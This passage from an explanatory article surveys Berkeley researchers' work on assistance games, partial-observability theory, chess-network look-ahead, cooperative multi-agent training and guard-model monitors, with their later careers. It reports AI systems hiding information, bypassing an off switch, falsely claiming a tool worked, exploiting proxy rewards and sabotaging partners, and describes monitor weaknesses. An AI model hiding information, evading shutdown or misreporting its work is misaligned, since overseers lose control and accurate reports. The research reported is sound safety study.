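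In each simulation, the assistant tries an action and draws the person's action from the network's predictions. It then scores the result by averaging over the blocks that might belong in each position. If a block has a 70% chance of being right, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The network also estimates how well things will go from there. After many simulations, the assistant takes an action the search favoured, and the network learns to imitate the search.

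In tests with a simulated builder and houses not seen in training, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so extra computation during use doesn't explain its advantage.

The simulated builder was crucial because the assistant learns to interpret people by practising with it. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. After three minutes of building alone, the people had finished 25% of the house on average. Models trained only to earn reward had finished about 80% and predicted people's actions poorly. One of them approximated Boltzmann rationality, the model of human error that Laidlaw had criticised in 2022. Models that only imitated the recordings were too slow, finishing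 about 9%. The best compromise used tree search to pursue the goal but favoured moves that were likely under the imitation model. It finished 26% and predicted people's actions well.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways modelled on how companies train language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, as code-completion tools do. The other received further training to imitate a human assistant. Working with the simulated builder, these two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The comparison was not a full test against RLHF, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply because people can't easily judge whether a single step left is better than a step up. The assistant trained to imitate a human had only about nine sessions to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence against imitation in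 general.

In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. The human expert was Micah Carroll, according to the paper's acknowledgements. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

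This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a scale that had seemed infeasible, but the system is still far from a general assistant. Every goal was a small grid of blocks, so the network could predict it one position at a time and the researchers could score progress exactly. Most requests to a chatbot can't be scored this way. The paper proposes that one language model could simulate a user with a written task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The judge would be given the task, which should make it harder to fool than an ordinary user. But its judgment would be a proxy reward, and an assistant could learn to exploit its errors. The simulated user would also have to closely resemble real chatbot users, who vary far more than people building houses from a plan.

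### Limits on what an ideal assistant will do

Emmons co-wrote two theory papers about what happens when the assistant and the person each see only part of the situation. Both papers assume that the assistant shares the person's goal and plans perfectly. Even such an assistant may hide information or not let people switch it off.

RLHF can teach an agent to hide error messages from its evaluator. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar but more hopeful example. The best assistant in an assistance game turns on the log, because the person needs to know whether an installation worked before running an experiment.

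They then describe three reasons for an ideal assistant to hide information:

- It may know something the person doesn't. If it can't send messages, it can remove incompatible versions from a list of software so that the person picks one that works.
- It may want to learn the person's preferences. It can make two similar computers look different and see which the person chooses.
- The person may make mistakes. A short summary can lead to better decisions than a full manual.

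Free communication in both directions removes the first two reasons if the person acts rationally, but real communication takes time and people can misunderstand it. The third reason can apply even when neither side has private information. The results make it harder to judge an assistant by its actions alone, since it might hide information to manipulate the person or to help them.

The other paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), concerns shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, 2016) had described a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, it does best to wait, provided the person is rational and knows everything the robot knows. The 2024 paper dropped the assumption about knowledge.

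In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, so the ideal assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

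Giving the person more information doesn't reliably make the assistant defer more. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but it sometimes acts alone if the person knows the full number. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always a best strategy in which it defers, but limited communication can make it defer less.

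Bypassing the switch benefits the person as measured by the game's shared reward. Garber and colleagues argue that it may still be worrying, because that reward may be another imperfect proxy that misses some of what the person cares about. Their model covers a single decision with a perfectly rational person, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Does a chess network look ahead?

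The work on rewards and assistants treats an AI system as something that pursues a goal, but it doesn't show whether a trained network chooses its actions by planning or by relying on a huge collection of rules of thumb. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Emmons, 2024) investigated this in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which processes each position once and outputs a probability for each legal move.

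The researchers wanted positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. Starting with 900,000 chess puzzles, they discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and kept the remaining puzzles that the full network solved, about 22,500. Each has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the follow-up before choosing the first move.

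Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, since these were more likely to involve something subtler than rules of thumb. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activity on one square in one layer with activity from the altered board, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became.

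Patching the square where the follow-up move would land, in layer 10 of the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison excluded the altered square and the landing square of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons.

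They also found a route by which this information could affect the decision. One attention head, a component that moves information between parts of a network, often carried information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In 92% of cases, it identified the square the follow-up move would land on. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights did so in 15% of cases, so the information came mostly from what Leela had learned rather than from the probe.

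The comparison with the most influential other square and the attention head linking the two moves both weaken the objection that the landing square of a winning follow-up is likely to be important anyway, for instance because it is near the enemy king. The patching shows that the network uses the information the probe finds, which the probe alone could not show.

None of this shows general search, which would mean comparing several lines of play. The researchers examined only the correct line, in difficult puzzles that Leela had already solved. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The paper doesn't explain how the network computes the follow-up, and its authors caution against drawing immediate conclusions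 about language models.

Cruz (2025) extended the finding in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which studied the same network. The paper found signs of look-ahead to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal was weak at that distance and the results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Disrupting the squares involved in one good line often made the network choose another. This suggests that the network considers more than one line, which is closer to search, but it doesn't show that the network explores alternatives systematically.

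Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the network's preferred move at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and in 97% of them the network rated the position after the correct move higher. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, often replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

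## Last projects, theses and employers, 2024 to 2026

An assistant trained with one simulated person may fail with a real person who behaves differently. Lauffer worked on a general form of this problem, which is how to train an agent to cope with unfamiliar partners.

### Cooperation without sabotage

Programs for chess and Go improve by playing against copies of themselves, because each copy gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses. In a cooperative game the copies share one score, so each learns to work around the other's weaknesses. Those weaknesses remain and show up when the agent plays with a new partner.

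Adversarial training does not solve this in cooperative games. It trains one agent, the adversary, to minimise the score of another, the victim, which then learns to fix the weaknesses that the adversary finds. In a cooperative game, the easiest way for the adversary to lower the victim's score is to stop cooperating. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the adversary ruins its own score too.

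They illustrate it with a one-move game. The victim chooses A or B, and the adversary chooses C, D or E. C goes well with A, and D goes well with B. E loses a point whatever the victim does, so the adversary always plays it. The victim learns nothing, because neither of its moves would have helped.

Their solution is to restrict the adversary to what they call rational policies, which are best responses to at least one partner policy (π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′, where BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′). E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. Against a victim that always plays A, the worst the adversary can now do is play D, which is the best response to a partner who plays B. The victim can respond by playing B more often. The game settles only when the victim plays A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 against any rational partner.

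This rule is hard to build into training directly. Rational Policy Gradient, the paper's algorithm, gives each adversarial agent a practice partner called a manipulator. The agent trains to score well with its manipulator, so it has no incentive to sabotage. The manipulator has the adversarial objective, but it can pursue it only by changing what the agent learns in practice. To hurt a victim that plays A, the manipulator plays B, so the agent learns to answer with D.

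Each update has two parts. The agent, with parameters θ, takes a step towards a higher score U with its manipulator, whose parameters are θ_M:

θ′ = θ + ∇_θ U(θ, θ_M)

The manipulator then changes its own parameters to improve the adversarial objective as measured after the agent's step:

θ_M ← θ_M + ∇_θ_M O(θ′)

The second gradient therefore runs through the agent's learning. The agent also practises a little with the partners it will eventually face. Otherwise a manipulator could lower the agent's score just by keeping those partners unfamiliar. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators.

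### What the agents learned

One use of the method is to find different ways of playing the same game. An existing technique, adversarial diversity, trains policies to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, on the theory that incompatible policies must use different strategies. The researchers compared three versions in a small kitchen in Overcooked, the soup-cooking game that Laidlaw used in 2022.

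| Training method | Score with a copy of itself | Score with other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

The first two methods' agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't serve any soup, which made it look as if the methods had found incompatible strategies. The agents in the last row cooperated perfectly with each other, and Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little room for different strategies. The last row's method did find different strategies in a coin-collecting game, where partners score if their coins match. Each policy learned to prefer a different colour. When two of them were paired, they started on different colours, then adapted and collected a matching coin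 for part of the reward.

CoMeDi is meant to prevent sabotage by making it hard for agents to tell whether they are playing with a copy of themselves. The paper uses another game with a single move to explain why this can fail. An agent can give up 0.1 points with its own partner to reduce the score with the other policy from 0 to −1. The agent observes nothing before it moves, so CoMeDi has nothing to disguise, and a method that rewards low scores with other policies still favours that choice.

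The method can also expose weaknesses in an already trained agent. One Overcooked agent scored 240 with a copy of itself, but the researchers found a rational partner with which it scored 4.6. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the partner went counterclockwise. Finding this partner is more useful than finding one that blocks the plates, because a new human teammate might well go counterclockwise too.

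The evidence that the method makes agents more robust is good but uneven. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, agents trained by ordinary self-play often scored close to zero with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained by the new method could adapt to almost any way of passing onions. In a version of the coin game that hid the partner's position, the result depended on the form of the method. The researchers tested each agent with an adversary that searched for partners with whom another player could do well but the agent could not. Agents from the diversity version averaged 0.25, not much better than the 0.16 of ordinary self-play, while agents trained against this kind of adversary averaged 0.84.

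The researchers have no proof that training always ends in rational policies. Their method takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial diversity and needs large batches of data. Their definition of rationality is also loose. If a partner makes it impossible to score, all of the agent's actions are equally good, so even sabotage is a best response to that partner. The trained agents showed no sign of using this loophole, but the reported scores come from programs playing small games with other programs.

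Lauffer also worked on language-model agents during an internship at the data company Scale AI in summer 2025. A small model trained to imitate a stronger one can make an early mistake and end up in a situation that the stronger model's demonstrations never covered. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had the small model start a task, switched to the stronger one at a random point, and trained the small model on the stronger one's part of the successful attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of these and ordinary demonstrations fixed 40.0% of the real software bugs in a standard test, compared with 36.0% after training on about the same number of ordinary demonstrations alone.

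### Monitors for unexpected failures

Laidlaw's most recent project was also about unfamiliar situations, but for guard models, which are second models that companies often use to flag unsafe chatbot conversations. Guard models learn from examples, so they may miss misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. This is hard to measure because existing guard models were already trained on most of the failures researchers know about.

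In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues solved this by training their own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, then testing the models on those seven. One was a chatbot falsely claiming that a tool had worked, as Carroll's booking chatbot had learned to do. In the training data, tools always worked and the conversations that used them were labelled safe, so a guard model could wrongly learn that any conversation that used a tool was safe.

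The researchers added detectors that check whether a conversation resembles the training data. One measured how improbable the text was according to a language model, and the other measured how far the model's internal activity was from its usual range. With both detectors, the share of failures caught rose from 39% to 45%, at a low rate of false alarms on ordinary conversations. That was a bigger gain than they got from a guard model 20 times as large.

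The six-point improvement is modest, and the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures. Such detectors also tend to flag harmless but unusual conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest adding those conversations to the training data so that they no longer look unusual, which would work better for kinds that recur often than for rare ones.

### Theses and employers

Emmons was the first of the five to finish. The computer science bibliography dblp dates his thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, to 2024. In it, he proves results about partially observable assistance games, starting with whether an assistant would hide information, a question from his paper with Oesterheld.

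He then became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. FAR.AI, a research non-profit he co-founded, still listed him at Google DeepMind in September 2025. By December, MATS described him as independent, with Google DeepMind as his most recent employer. A copy of his homepage from April 2026 lists him at Anthropic, though MATS still listed Google DeepMind as his most recent employer that month.

Lauffer finished his doctorate in May 2026, according to his CV. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, published on 2 July, confirms that he had finished and would join Google DeepMind as a research scientist. The Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR, 2026) also lists Google DeepMind as his next employer.

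Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, less than three years after starting at Berkeley. According to his profile on the forum LessWrong, he is a research scientist on the company's AGI Safety & Alignment team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Carroll was at OpenAI in December 2025, on leave from his doctorate.

Laidlaw's position is less clear. The monitoring paper, dated 26 May 2026, lists his affiliation as Berkeley, but researchers often name the place where they did the work even after leaving. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of Berkeley theses from that June, has nothing by Laidlaw, Carroll or Jenner. It also omits Lauffer, who had finished, so a missing entry is weak evidence that someone hadn't finished.

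The list does include Hanlin Zhu, another of Russell's students, whose thesis was about how language models reason and how to improve their reasoning. According to BAIR, he was going to OpenAI. Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer, who had worked with Emmons on a test of chatbot jailbreaks, also went to OpenAI.

| Student | Doctorate | Thesis | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Emmons | Finished, 2024 | *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* | Google DeepMind until 2025; Anthropic by April 2026, according to his homepage |
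| Niklas Lauffer | Finished, 2026 | Title not found | Google DeepMind (announced 2026) |
| Hanlin Zhu | Finished, 2026 | *Towards Understanding and Improving Large Language Model Reasoning* | OpenAI (announced 2026) |
| Micah Carroll | On leave in December 2025 | None found | OpenAI by December 2025 |
| Erik Jenner | Completion not confirmed | None found | Google DeepMind from February 2025 |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Completion not confirmed | None found | None found; Berkeley affiliation in May 2026 |

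Anca Dragan, Carroll's adviser, and Rohin Shah, who had done his doctorate at CHAI, already worked on safety at Google DeepMind. Dragan directs AI safety and alignment there and is also an associate professor at Berkeley, according to FAR.AI's page *Anca Dragan*.

### Work after Berkeley

Emmons and Jenner continued to work together at Google DeepMind. With Shah and others, they studied whether people can catch misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Both contributed to a 2025 paper by researchers from many organisations, who called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

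In January 2026, Emmons and many co-authors published a paper on independent audits of leading AI developers' safety and security practices. That spring, MATS listed him as a mentor for research on third-party safety evaluations.

Lauffer planned to work on safety guarantees for language-model agents that act in the real world. He told the Cooperative AI Foundation that fixed tests are too easy to game and too unlike real conditions. He wants researchers to study how groups of agents behave as they interact and adapt to one another.
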